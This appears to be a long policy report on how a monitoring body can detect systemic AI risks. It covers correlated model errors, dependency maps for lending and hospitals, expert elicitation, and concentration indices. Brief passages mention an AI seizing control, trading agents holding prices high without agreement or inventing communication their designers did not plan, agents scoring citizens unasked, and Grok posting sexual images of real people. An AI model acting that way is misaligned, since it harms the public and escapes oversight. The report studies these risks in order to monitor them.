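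When models fail on the same question, it is less worrying if they give different wrong answers, since people can at least notice the disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. The pattern is similar in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and that a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

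Buying a model from a different company may not help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined the internal signals of 15 models as they judged whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and a second way of reading the signals showed no improvement.

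Some results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while the errors of eight other models correlated with one another at about 0.90. Claude and Gemini also performed best, which goes against Kim and colleagues' finding that better models become more alike.

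Models may make the same errors because some questions are hard, just as two students can both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent, and the correlation emerged as they added other companies' models. In the more varied Hugging Face data, they concluded that some monoculture was real, since the models clustered by who had made them and not by subject.

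For a monitoring body, this dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the danger. If every available model misses a rare kind of heart attack, patients suffer the same harm whether the cases are inherently hard or the models learned from the same flawed data. A model trained on different data might help if the data is at fault, but if the cases are hard, hospitals need a doctor to check. The sensible default is to assume that two models are partly dependent until somebody has tested them together on the same task.

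Correlated errors don't always increase total harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, because a firm that loses its first choice moves down its list. The earlier example, in which all ten employers rejected the same 200 applicants, assumed that employers reject a fixed share of people and never move down their lists. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the loss of information when one algorithm replaces many separate judgments.

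Their reply works for hiring because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. Nothing similar limits the number of patients who can receive a wrong dose, so each additional hospital with the same fault adds to the harm.

### Agents that react to one another

All these measurements come from asking each model a question once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) notes that research on monoculture has mostly studied such one-off decisions, while AI agents in financial markets keep reacting to what the others have just done.

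Suppose 10,000 homes have batteries, and an AI agent in each home buys electricity when it is cheap. The price drops at two in the morning, and every agent starts charging at 5 kilowatts. Together they draw 50 megawatts that the grid operator did not expect. The price jumps, all the agents stop, the price falls and they start again. Each agent is doing what its owner wants, and an engineer who tested one alone would find nothing wrong.

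Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent when it comes from the interaction between components and nobody can deduce it from any one of them. They work through two scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, trading agents might follow one another, keep prices high without agreeing to, or develop ways of communicating that their designers did not plan. In the welfare system, agents might end up scoring citizens even though nobody had asked for a scoring system.

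These scenarios are constructed, so they help a body decide what to look for but don't show how likely it is. A developer's safety test of a single agent cannot rule out this kind of failure, so someone has to test many agents together, preferably including agents from competing companies.

### A model inside a platform

The sexual images that Grok made of people on X show how a platform can amplify a model's failure. Users could request an image in a public reply, and Grok posted the result where everyone following the conversation could see it. Some of those people then made their own requests. If Grok had been a separate image app, only the requester would have seen the image at first, and the idea of making such images would have spread more slowly.

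The strength of this feedback greatly affects the total number of images. Suppose 100 people ask for such images unprompted, and each image leads to an average of m further requests. If m is below 1, the total is 100 ÷ (1 − m), which gives 200 images when m is 0.5 and 1,000 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until the company intervenes or people lose interest. These figures are illustrative, but X could estimate m by checking how many requests came from users who had just seen another such image. Testing Grok on its own could show that it would make the images, but not how fast they would multiply.

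EU law makes it easy for a platform and a model developer to each assess only their own part. Hacker and colleagues note that under the AI Act's preamble, a very large platform is presumed to have met the Act's duties for a built-in model if it manages its risks under the Digital Services Act. The exception is when significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. They think this can work only if one assessment covers the combination. The platform would examine how the model changes the platform's existing risks, the developer would examine the model as people use it on the platform, and both would look for harms that neither product creates alone.

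Feedback can also be much less visible. Recommendation systems learn from what people click on, and their recommendations then affect what people click on next. Hacker and colleagues argue that this may create echo chambers and damage public debate, a harm much harder to measure than the number of images.

### A model inside an institution

When institutions act on a model's mistakes, their actions can create evidence that the model was right. Hacker and colleagues give the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the other. The software divides patrols in the same ratio. Officers find offences roughly in proportion to the time they spend looking, so next year's records again show 60 and 40, and the prediction seems correct.

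Checking the software against police records would not expose this error. A body would need evidence from outside the loop, such as a survey asking residents of both districts whether they have been victims of crime. A bank has the same problem if its repayment data covers only the applicants its model approved.

### Damage that builds up slowly

Each failure described so far had a recognisable start. Darius and colleagues also count slow erosion as a systemic risk. Their example is political polarisation, which they link to the way social media ranks posts.

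Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Hacker's co-authors, developed the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is one overwhelming event, such as a highly capable AI system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, including manipulation, insecure computer systems and loss of trust. These disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

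*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route that requires no malfunction. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of people's work, these institutions have less reason to pay attention to what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies depends less on its citizens' consent. Each step may be reasonable for whoever takes it, but people could still lose their influence over governments and companies.

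The main objection is that slow change from AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary social change. Almost any bad trend could then be taken as support for the theory, which makes it not much use for monitoring. Suppose trust in a country's courts falls from 50 to 45 percent in the five years after lawyers and judges start using AI. If trust was already falling by one point a year, the old trend explains the entire drop. Even if trust was stable before, a recession or a corruption scandal might be responsible. It is similarly hard to tell how much social media contributes to polarisation, because there is no otherwise identical country without social media to compare.

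The objection is strong against broad claims about society but weaker against claims about particular dependencies. A monitoring body can ask a hospital to run its emergency department without AI for one day each year. If waiting times on that day double over three years, the hospital has become less able to cope without AI, whatever is happening in the rest of society. Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few people mind that accountants have got worse at long division, but a hospital may need its old skills if its AI supplier fails.

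### A dependency map for lending

A dependency map shows what a service needs to work and what those things need in turn. Lending is a good example because financial supervisors already worry about it. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets regulators oversee suppliers the financial system depends on, and many expected them to bring major AI and cloud companies under it.

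Suppose a country has ten lenders that use AI to assess loan applications. The body starts with the service it wants to protect, which is people's ability to borrow. It asks each lender where its credit software comes from, each software company which model it uses, and each model's developer where it runs.

| Lenders | Credit software | Underlying model | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vendor 1 | Model M | Cloud X |
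| 3 | Vendor 2 | Model M | Cloud X |
| 1 | Built in-house | Model M | Cloud X |
| 2 | Vendor 3 | Model N | Cloud X |

A fault in Model M would reach eight of the ten lenders, and an outage at Cloud X would reach all ten, but a supervisor who looked only at the lenders' own contracts would see no shared failure that could affect more than four. The body should also weight lenders by how much they lend. If the two that use Model N make half of all loans, Model M is less important than it would be if all ten lent equally. The body should also note how long each lender could manage without the software, since one that can process applications by hand for a week is in a much better position than one that has dismissed the staff who knew how.

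The table covers shared failures, but to trace cascades, the map must also show links between the lenders. Suppose Model M misreads some payments and marks reliable customers as late. The eight lenders report this to a credit bureau, a company that keeps borrowers' payment histories. The other two lenders consult the bureau and turn the same customers away, even though their own software is working properly. Switching off Model M would prevent new errors, but the old ones would stay in the bureau's records until someone corrected them.

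Some links involve no contract or payment. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) calls banks "algorithmically coupled" when similar models, data or vendors make their AI-driven decisions move together, even if the banks have no direct financial ties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that seemingly independent models may share vulnerabilities. The table lists models M and N separately, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that they may wrongly reject many of the same people. The body could test this by giving both models the same set of old applications and comparing their mistakes.

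Other dependencies would not appear in the lenders' answers. Employees may paste applications into a chatbot that their bank never approved, and applicants may use Model M to write the documents that Model M then assesses. The developer can replace the model overnight, so the body needs to record versions and dates. The body also can't use the map to predict how the lenders' systems would react to one another in a recession, when they might all cut lending at the same time and push more borrowers into default. Finally, the map covers only one sector. Insurers and landlords may use Model M as well, so a family that it wrongly marks as unreliable could be refused a loan, insurance and a flat.

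## Looking for risks before they cause harm

A dependency map can show how far a fault could spread, but only once someone has thought of the fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Specialists in nuclear safety and flight control have structured methods for anticipating accidents, but few people who assess AI risks use them.

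A monitoring body can choose from at least five methods. They fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic literature review | Published research and a set of search terms | Risks that researchers have already described | Misses anything unpublished or described in other words |
| Horizon scanning | News, new research, incident reports, tips from practitioners | Early signs worth following up | Produces too many signs, most of them false alarms |
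| Delphi study | A list of risks and a panel of experts | Estimates, reasons and remaining disagreements | Repeats the panel's blind spots |
| Scenario exercise | A service, its dependency map and the people who run it | Possible chains of events, and points where someone could step in | Makes a vivid story seem likelier than it is |
| Structured identification | A diagram of a system's parts | Ways in which each part could fail, with the effects | Misses failures that arise between parts |

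### Reviewing what researchers have written

In a systematic review, reviewers write down their question and their rules for including documents before they start, so others can check or repeat the work. They search databases, remove duplicates, screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining documents and sort their contents into categories.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, is based on a review of academic literature. It quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but takes the term to mean large-scale risks to society, which is broader than the failure of a particular system. The team searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers screened these independently and kept 112, then narrowed them to 86 after a thorough check.

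The review of 86 documents identified 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also listed 50 factors that cause or contribute to these risks, such as dependence on a few providers and people's tendency to trust automated answers too much.

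The reviewers discarded 1,340 documents, or 92 percent, after reading only the title and abstract. Their choice of search terms had already excluded others. One search matched words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere in a record, and 13 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. Another required set phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm", and 25 percent of the sample were relevant. They chose the second search, which saved a lot of reading but would miss a paper on hospitals failing together if it used none of the phrases. "Algorithmic monoculture" is one of the 50 sources, yet neither Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper on it nor Bommasani and Creel's is among the 86 documents.

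The reviewers also narrowed the review by excluding newspapers, blogs and anything not in English. Near the end, they dropped a document on the International Monetary Fund's view of generative AI in finance because it was not academic. They also dropped *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* because they judged that it did not discuss risks, although its title suggests it is relevant to how AI systems fail together.

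The reviewers could not have found a problem that only hospital staff or a developer's engineers knew about, whatever search terms they used. They tested their searches in May 2024, so they also could not have found research on the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. They listed the categories alphabetically and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. A risk's inclusion therefore shows that academics have written about it, but a multi-stakeholder body still has to work out how much it matters.

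A new body can save much of this work by starting from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues built this database by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). But *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) points out that such taxonomies mostly organise known risks and do little to anticipate new ones in particular uses. AI agents can help to brainstorm more risks, though a group of agents may overlook the same ones if their models share blind spots.

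### Scanning for early signs

Horizon scanning means looking for early signs of change instead of waiting for finished research. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) explains that nobody can predict which new diseases will emerge, but people can examine signals that suggest a threat is coming.

A body could give each member a few sources to watch, including AI incident databases, and ask for a short note on anything unusual. A note might report that IT managers at two hospitals have complained that a supplier changed its model without telling them. Every month, the body would merge duplicates, score each note for novelty and possible impact, and assign someone to follow up on the highest-scoring ones.

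Real warnings are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose members write 1,000 notes a year and ten of them concern a real systemic problem. If the group keeps 80 percent of the real warnings and wrongly keeps 10 percent of the rest, it will have 8 real warnings and 99 false alarms. This is still useful because it raises the share of real warnings from 1 percent to 7.5 percent. But most of the remaining notes are false alarms, so the next step has to take little effort, such as a phone call to a third hospital. Group scoring can also remove a sign that only one member can understand, so each member should be able to keep one note under review each month whatever the others think.

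There is little evidence on how well horizon scanning works, and most of it comes from outside AI. In 2018, the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases included SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, and "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. The list included the right kind of threat but didn't indicate when or where a pandemic would start, and many governments were still unprepared.

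A fairer test of this kind of forecasting is to go back to an old list of emerging issues and count the misses as well as the hits. In 2019, William Sutherland and colleagues reviewed 15 topics they had identified ten years earlier as emerging issues in nature conservation. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution, had since had widespread effects, while three had not emerged at all. That is a respectable record, but some of the judges had helped choose the topics, and they could not easily count the important issues they had failed to list. An AI body should therefore keep its notes on the risks it decides not to list. Without them, it can't tell whether a surprise was impossible to foresee or whether somebody had raised it and been outvoted.

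### Asking experts once

A survey is the simplest way to collect expert judgment. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) used one to compare 27 measures developers could take, such as outside audits and whistleblower protection. The researchers arrived at these 27 by refining a longer list after 15 people at a conference rated 37 measures.

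Experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each expert gave 108 ratings. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and could explain their answers.

Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information drew the most agreement from experts, at 70 to 91 percent depending on the risk. For measures taken before release, agreement was 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments and 62 to 87 percent for outside audits. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in the ten measures they chose. At least 91 percent thought each measure was technically feasible.

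The experts rated measures rather than risks, so these figures can't show which of the four risks is largest. They might also all agree that a measure would help but expect it to help only a little. And the researchers told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which are the things most likely to go wrong in practice.

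The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers approached 303 experts; 76 completed the survey and 29 started but didn't finish. Only six of the 76 worked in industry, less than half of industry's share of those invited, and AI safety specialists were the largest group. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that academics and people at non-profits may worry more about AI than people in industry do.

Suppose 57 of the 76 respondents (75 percent) agreed with a statement. If none of the other 227 experts agreed, agreement across the whole group would be 19 percent, and if all of them did, 94 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the result depends on the people who did not answer. A body running its own survey should telephone a few non-respondents and ask them two or three of the questions.

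### Asking again, with the reasons

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then answer again and can change their minds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the reasons help reveal when two people have understood a question differently.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, asking about the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT repository. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the unedited comments explaining them.

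On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0 percent for the concentration of power if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12 percent.

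The meaning of these numbers depends on the definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. One expert might have been thinking of a pandemic and another of an expensive run of cyberattacks. The order of the risks is also uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities and 12.1 to 24.8 percent for concentration of power.

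The study also asked all the experts which three risks worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure and twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that some risks outside people's own field may stand out more to them, or that people may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The second possibility is a good reason for a body concerned with slow damage to whole systems to look at both rankings.

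Dropouts can distort the results of repeated rounds. In this study, 214 experts, or 79 percent, completed all three. If seven experts on a panel say 5 percent and three say 40 percent, the average is 15.5 percent. If two of those three then leave, the average falls to 9.4 percent and the panel seems to be reaching agreement, although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with the first-round answers of those who stayed.

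### Turning several estimates into one

Suppose three experts put the chance of a shared failure in a country's hospitals over the next five years at 1, 5 and 20 percent. The simple average is 8.7 percent.

Another method works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the cube root:

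∛(1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4) = 1/19.6

Odds of 1 to 19.6 are a probability of 1 ÷ 20.6, or 4.9 percent.

The simple average makes sense if the experts have different theories of how the system works and the body can't tell which theory is right. If each of three theories has a one-in-three chance of being right, the overall probability is the simple average. A 20 percent estimate should then count as much as the others, because the expert who gave it may be the only one who has understood the danger.

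Averaging log-odds makes more sense if the experts broadly share a theory and differ because each has made errors in weighing the evidence. A move from 1 to 2 percent is a large change in opinion, and log-odds averaging treats it as one, while the simple average hardly changes. But one very confident optimist can dominate the log-odds result. If the lowest estimate were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the pooled figure would drop from 4.9 to 1.1 percent, while the simple average would fall from 8.7 to 8.3 percent. If an expert answered zero, the log-odds result would be zero too.

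Neither average is right if the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. If all three started at 5 percent, and each then learned something different that raised their estimate to 20 percent, both averages would be 20 percent. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who knew all three would reach odds of 5.6 to 1, or 85 percent. Experts who have read the same papers are nowhere near this independent, but the example is still a good reason to have them exchange evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

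The choice of method can change a decision. If the failure would cost €1 billion, a safeguard that prevented it would be worth €87 million by the simple average and €49 million by log-odds. A body would therefore buy a €60 million safeguard if it used the simple average, but not if it used log-odds.

Whichever method it uses, the body should publish the individual estimates beside the pooled one. Estimates of 1, 5 and 20 percent have the same average as estimates of 7, 9 and 10 percent (8.7 percent), but only the experts in the second group basically agree. When estimates differ as much as those in the first group, the body should find out why before it spends any money.

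### How good expert forecasts have been

Nobody can check the Delphi panel's probabilities before 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panellists are specialists in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than "superforecasters", people who have predicted other events unusually well. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

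Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, despite their good record elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2 percent, while specialists put it at about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, sooner than either group thought likely.

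One question isn't enough to show who forecasts better, and predicting what AI can do is different from predicting harm. Still, the result suggests that a low estimate of AI risk from a good general forecaster is only weak reassurance. A body can gather better evidence by also asking its experts for short-term forecasts, such as whether a major cloud provider will have an outage of more than six hours this year, and scoring their accuracy.

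### Working through a particular system

Experts asked about "weapons and cyberattacks" or "power centralisation" have to think in broad terms. Scenario exercises and structured risk identification start from one real system, so they can find risks that a general list would miss.

For a scenario exercise, the body might gather emergency doctors, hospital IT staff, the software supplier and the model's developer. The organiser describes an opening event, such as a model update on a Friday evening that makes the triage tool underrate chest pain in women. Everyone says what they would notice, whom they would call and what they would do next. The organiser then makes things worse, perhaps by closing the supplier's helpline for the weekend. The exercise is useful for the gaps it reveals, such as no one in the room having the authority to switch off the tool in every hospital at once.

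Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. A story with five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of following from the last, has only a 17 percent chance of happening in full. The body should therefore use scenarios to find weaknesses and estimate probabilities by other means.

Engineers use more systematic techniques, such as failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists every part of a system and asks how each could fail, what would happen as a result and whether anyone would notice. It scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to decide what to deal with first. This can mislead, because a failure that would kill many people might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, the same as a nuisance that scores 3 × 5 × 4.

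A deeper problem for systemic risk is that the team examines one part at a time. In the earlier example of home batteries that all charge at two in the morning, every battery would pass. The team would need to add the connections between parts to its list and ask what happens when many copies of the same part act together.

General-purpose models are hard to analyse in this way because nobody knows all the uses people will find for them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. EU law now requires the largest developers to do some of this work. A body that monitors hospitals or banks has an easier task than those developers because it can limit itself to the uses in its own sector.

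### When experts are using different models of the risk

Pooling estimates assumes that everyone is estimating the same thing. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario use the term "convergence problem" for cases where they aren't. According to Hacker and colleagues' summary, researchers from different fields may describe the same systemic risk in incompatible ways without any of them being wrong, and no regulator or platform has a principled basis for imposing a single account.

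Experts can reach different conclusions about the risk that chatbots damage an election. A computer scientist might ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about voting and find that 50 answers are false. A political scientist might compare regions with heavy and light use of the chatbot and detect no effect on turnout or results. A lawyer might argue that the false answers are a serious harm whether or not they changed the result, because people have a right to accurate information about how to vote. All three may have done their work well, but averaging their conclusions would be meaningless because they address different questions.

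More data will settle some of these disputes. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreements about who was vulnerable to a risk were mostly factual, while those about who was responsible were mostly about values. People with different values can disagree even when they accept the same figures. Suppose one hiring system wrongly rejects 200 applicants spread evenly across the population, and another wrongly rejects 150, of whom 120 belong to one small minority. Someone who counts total errors will prefer the second system, while someone concerned with discrimination will prefer the first.

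For this reason, *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats who takes part in defining systemic risks as a central question. People can define a risk only in relation to an interest it would harm. A panel of engineers and economists might never list the lawyer's version of the election risk, however carefully it collected the estimates.

AlgorithmWatch's *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency* (2025) presents Oliver Marsh and Michele Loi's proposal to separate research on systemic risks from compliance. Researchers would remain free to study these risks in many ways, and public bodies would collect and compare the results without declaring one method the best. Regulators would use a clearer, more standard process to judge whether a platform's own risk assessment was good enough. A platform could choose its method but would have to justify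 its conclusions against research that had reached different ones.

One objection is that platforms would choose whichever method made them look safest. The duty to answer contrary research is meant to prevent this, and outsiders could point to work that a platform had ignored. Whether it would succeed depends on regulators having enough staff and expertise to recognise when a long justification is a weak one. A single compulsory metric still has a worse weakness, because every platform could improve its score without reducing the harm.

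A monitoring body can do something similar on a smaller scale. It can record which account of the risk each estimate is based on, and pool only estimates based on the same account. It can ask people with rival accounts to agree in advance on a study whose result would change one side's mind. It can also look for steps that make sense whichever account is right. For example, the computer scientist, the political scientist and the lawyer would probably all want chatbots to send voters to the official election website.

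### A ranked shortlist

After this work, a body may have a hundred candidate risks but only enough staff to follow perhaps five or ten. It can first use the earlier sorting questions to remove local risks, and merge those that describe the same failure. Then it has to rank the rest.

The table shows part of a hypothetical shortlist of risks for a national health service. Three experts estimated the chance of each event over five years, and a separate group of doctors estimated how many people would die if it happened.

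| Candidate | Experts' estimates | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths, simple average | Expected deaths, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most hospitals' triage tools underrate the same kind of heart attack | 1%, 5%, 20% | 400 | 35 | 19 |
| A cloud outage stops triage and scheduling for a week | 10%, 15%, 20% | 150 | 23 | 22 |
| Staff can no longer triage safely when the tool is down | 30%, 40%, 50% | 40 | 16 | 16 |
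| Errors in AI-written notes spread through shared patient records | No agreed definition of the harm | Unknown | Unranked | Unranked |

The faulty triage tools rank first by the simple average, while the cloud outage ranks first by the average of log-odds. The body should report both rankings, treat the two risks as tied, and ask why one expert said 1 percent and another said 20. If only the second expert knew how many hospitals share a model, a few days of work on the dependency map would do more to settle the order than another round of voting.

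The third risk would also make the second one worse, because a week without the tool does more damage if staff have forgotten how to work without it. Adding up the expected deaths row by row would miss this interaction, so the list needs a note wherever one risk makes another worse.

The risk from patient records stays on the list without a rank. Leaving it off would treat a lack of agreement as evidence of safety, and inventing a number for it would be no better. The body can give someone three months to propose a definition that works for doctors, patients and record-keepers.

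For every entry, ranked or not, the body should record who proposed it, which methods revealed it, how the failure would spread, and what finding would move it up or down. It should keep the same record for candidates it dropped, with a date for reviewing them again.

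## Choosing indicators and reading them

An indicator is a quantity that a body measures repeatedly because a change in it is evidence about a risk. The top entry on the hospital shortlist is that most triage tools underrate the same kind of heart attack. This risk could get worse because the tools make more mistakes, because more hospitals buy them, because doctors stop checking them, or because hospitals using different models switch to the same one. Any of these can happen without the others, so the body needs a separate indicator for each.

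| What to measure | Indicator for the triage risk | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of 500 fixed test cases that the tool rates correctly | Tests on every new version |
| Adoption | Share of emergency patients whom an AI tool sorts | Hospitals |
| Dependence | Increase in waiting times when the tool is off | Outages and planned drills |
| Concentration | Share of patients sorted by each underlying model | The dependency map |
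| Correlation of errors | Share of test cases that every model gets wrong | The same tests |
| Realised harm | Deaths from heart attacks that a tool had rated as minor | Patient records |

Realised harm is a lagging indicator because it rises only after patients have suffered. The others are leading indicators, which can change before anyone is hurt.

Lagging indicators can take years to reveal a problem. Suppose about 400 people in a region die of heart attacks each year, and a faulty model update adds 20 deaths a year. Chance typically moves the yearly total by about 20 (the square root of 400), so one year's figures would look normal. After four years, the excess would be about 80 deaths, twice the typical random variation of 40, because random variation grows only with the square root of time. If the body ran its 500 test cases on the updated model and the number of misses rose from 10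 to 30, it would detect the problem the same afternoon.

Leading indicators can rise for years without any harm following. Hospitals may depend more on a triage tool, for example, simply because it works well. A body can test an indicator of dependence by writing down a prediction, such as that the hospitals most dependent on the tool will have the longest delays in the next outage. If they don't, the indicator needs changing.

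### Measuring concentration at the right level

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It runs from almost zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Ten credit software vendors with 10 percent of the market each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, which looks healthy. But if seven of them build on one AI model and three on another, the shares at model level are 70 and 30 percent, and the score is 70² + 30² = 5,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be equally concentrated, which is ten at vendor level and only 1.7 at model level. If both models run on the same cloud service, the score at cloud level is 10,000.

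Which score to use depends on the shock. The vendor score is the right one for a vendor's bankruptcy, the model score for a faulty update, and the cloud score for an outage. A body worried about export bans or sanctions might calculate concentration by country. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 percent, and China's at 15 percent.

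The index treats two different models as fully independent, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that they rarely are. A body can allow for this by adding a term for each pair of models: twice the product of their shares, multiplied by the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine models, the score of 5,800 rises to

70² + 30² + 2 × 70 × 30 × 0.39 = 7,438

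which is equivalent to about 1.3 independent models.

The index also leaves out adoption. It would be 5,800 whether 5 or 95 percent of lenders used AI, so it should always appear with the adoption figure.

### Two measures from banking

Banking has the most developed measures of systemic risk, and two of the best known estimate what would happen in bad conditions instead of on an average day.

CoVaR builds on "value at risk", the loss that a bank exceeds in only a small share of weeks, such as 1 percent. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, calculated the value at risk of the entire financial system on the condition that one bank was in trouble. The bank's contribution to systemic risk is a difference:

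ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − system's value at risk when the bank is in its usual state

"Distress" means that the bank's own loss has reached its value at risk, and the "usual state" is its median result. If the system's value at risk is £20 billion when the bank is in its usual state and £50 billion when it is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is £30 billion. The bank does not necessarily cause the extra losses, because the figure could be just as large if a fall in house prices hit that bank and all the others at once.

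SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle (2017) developed, is an estimate of how much capital a bank would be short of after a market crash:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

Here D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, and k is the fraction of its assets that its own capital should cover, often 8 percent. LRMES is the fraction of its share value that the bank would probably lose in the crash. Suppose a bank has debts of £900 billion, its shares are worth £100 billion, and a crash would halve their value. Its SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 100 = £26 billion. Adding up the shortfalls of all the banks that have one gives an estimate of what a rescue might cost.

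Neither measure can be applied directly to AI, mainly because both depend on share prices. A bank's share price changes throughout the day as investors learn about its losses, but no market prices the accuracy of a triage tool. A developer's share price, if it has one, reflects expected profits, which a wrong triage decision may barely affect because patients bear most of the harm.

The shortage of relevant historical data is another problem. Five years of trading contain about 1,250 days, so even a bank has only 12 or 13 days in its worst 1 percent, and economists need statistical models to draw conclusions from so few. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, and the old version's worst days may be a poor guide to the new one's. It is also harder to find a common unit of measurement for AI risks. A bank can use a pound of capital to cover any kind of loss, but a spare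 nurse in one town can't make up for a misdiagnosis in another.

The reasoning behind SRISK and CoVaR is still useful. To build a measure like SRISK, a body could ask each emergency department how many patients it could treat per day with its AI tools switched off. A department that receives 200 patients a day and could treat 150 has a shortfall of 50. Another that receives 120 and could treat 140 has no shortfall, but its 20 spare places help the first department only if ambulances can reach the second in time. To build a measure like CoVaR, the body could compare the region's longest waiting times during outages of one model with the longest on ordinary days.

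### What financial authorities know about AI

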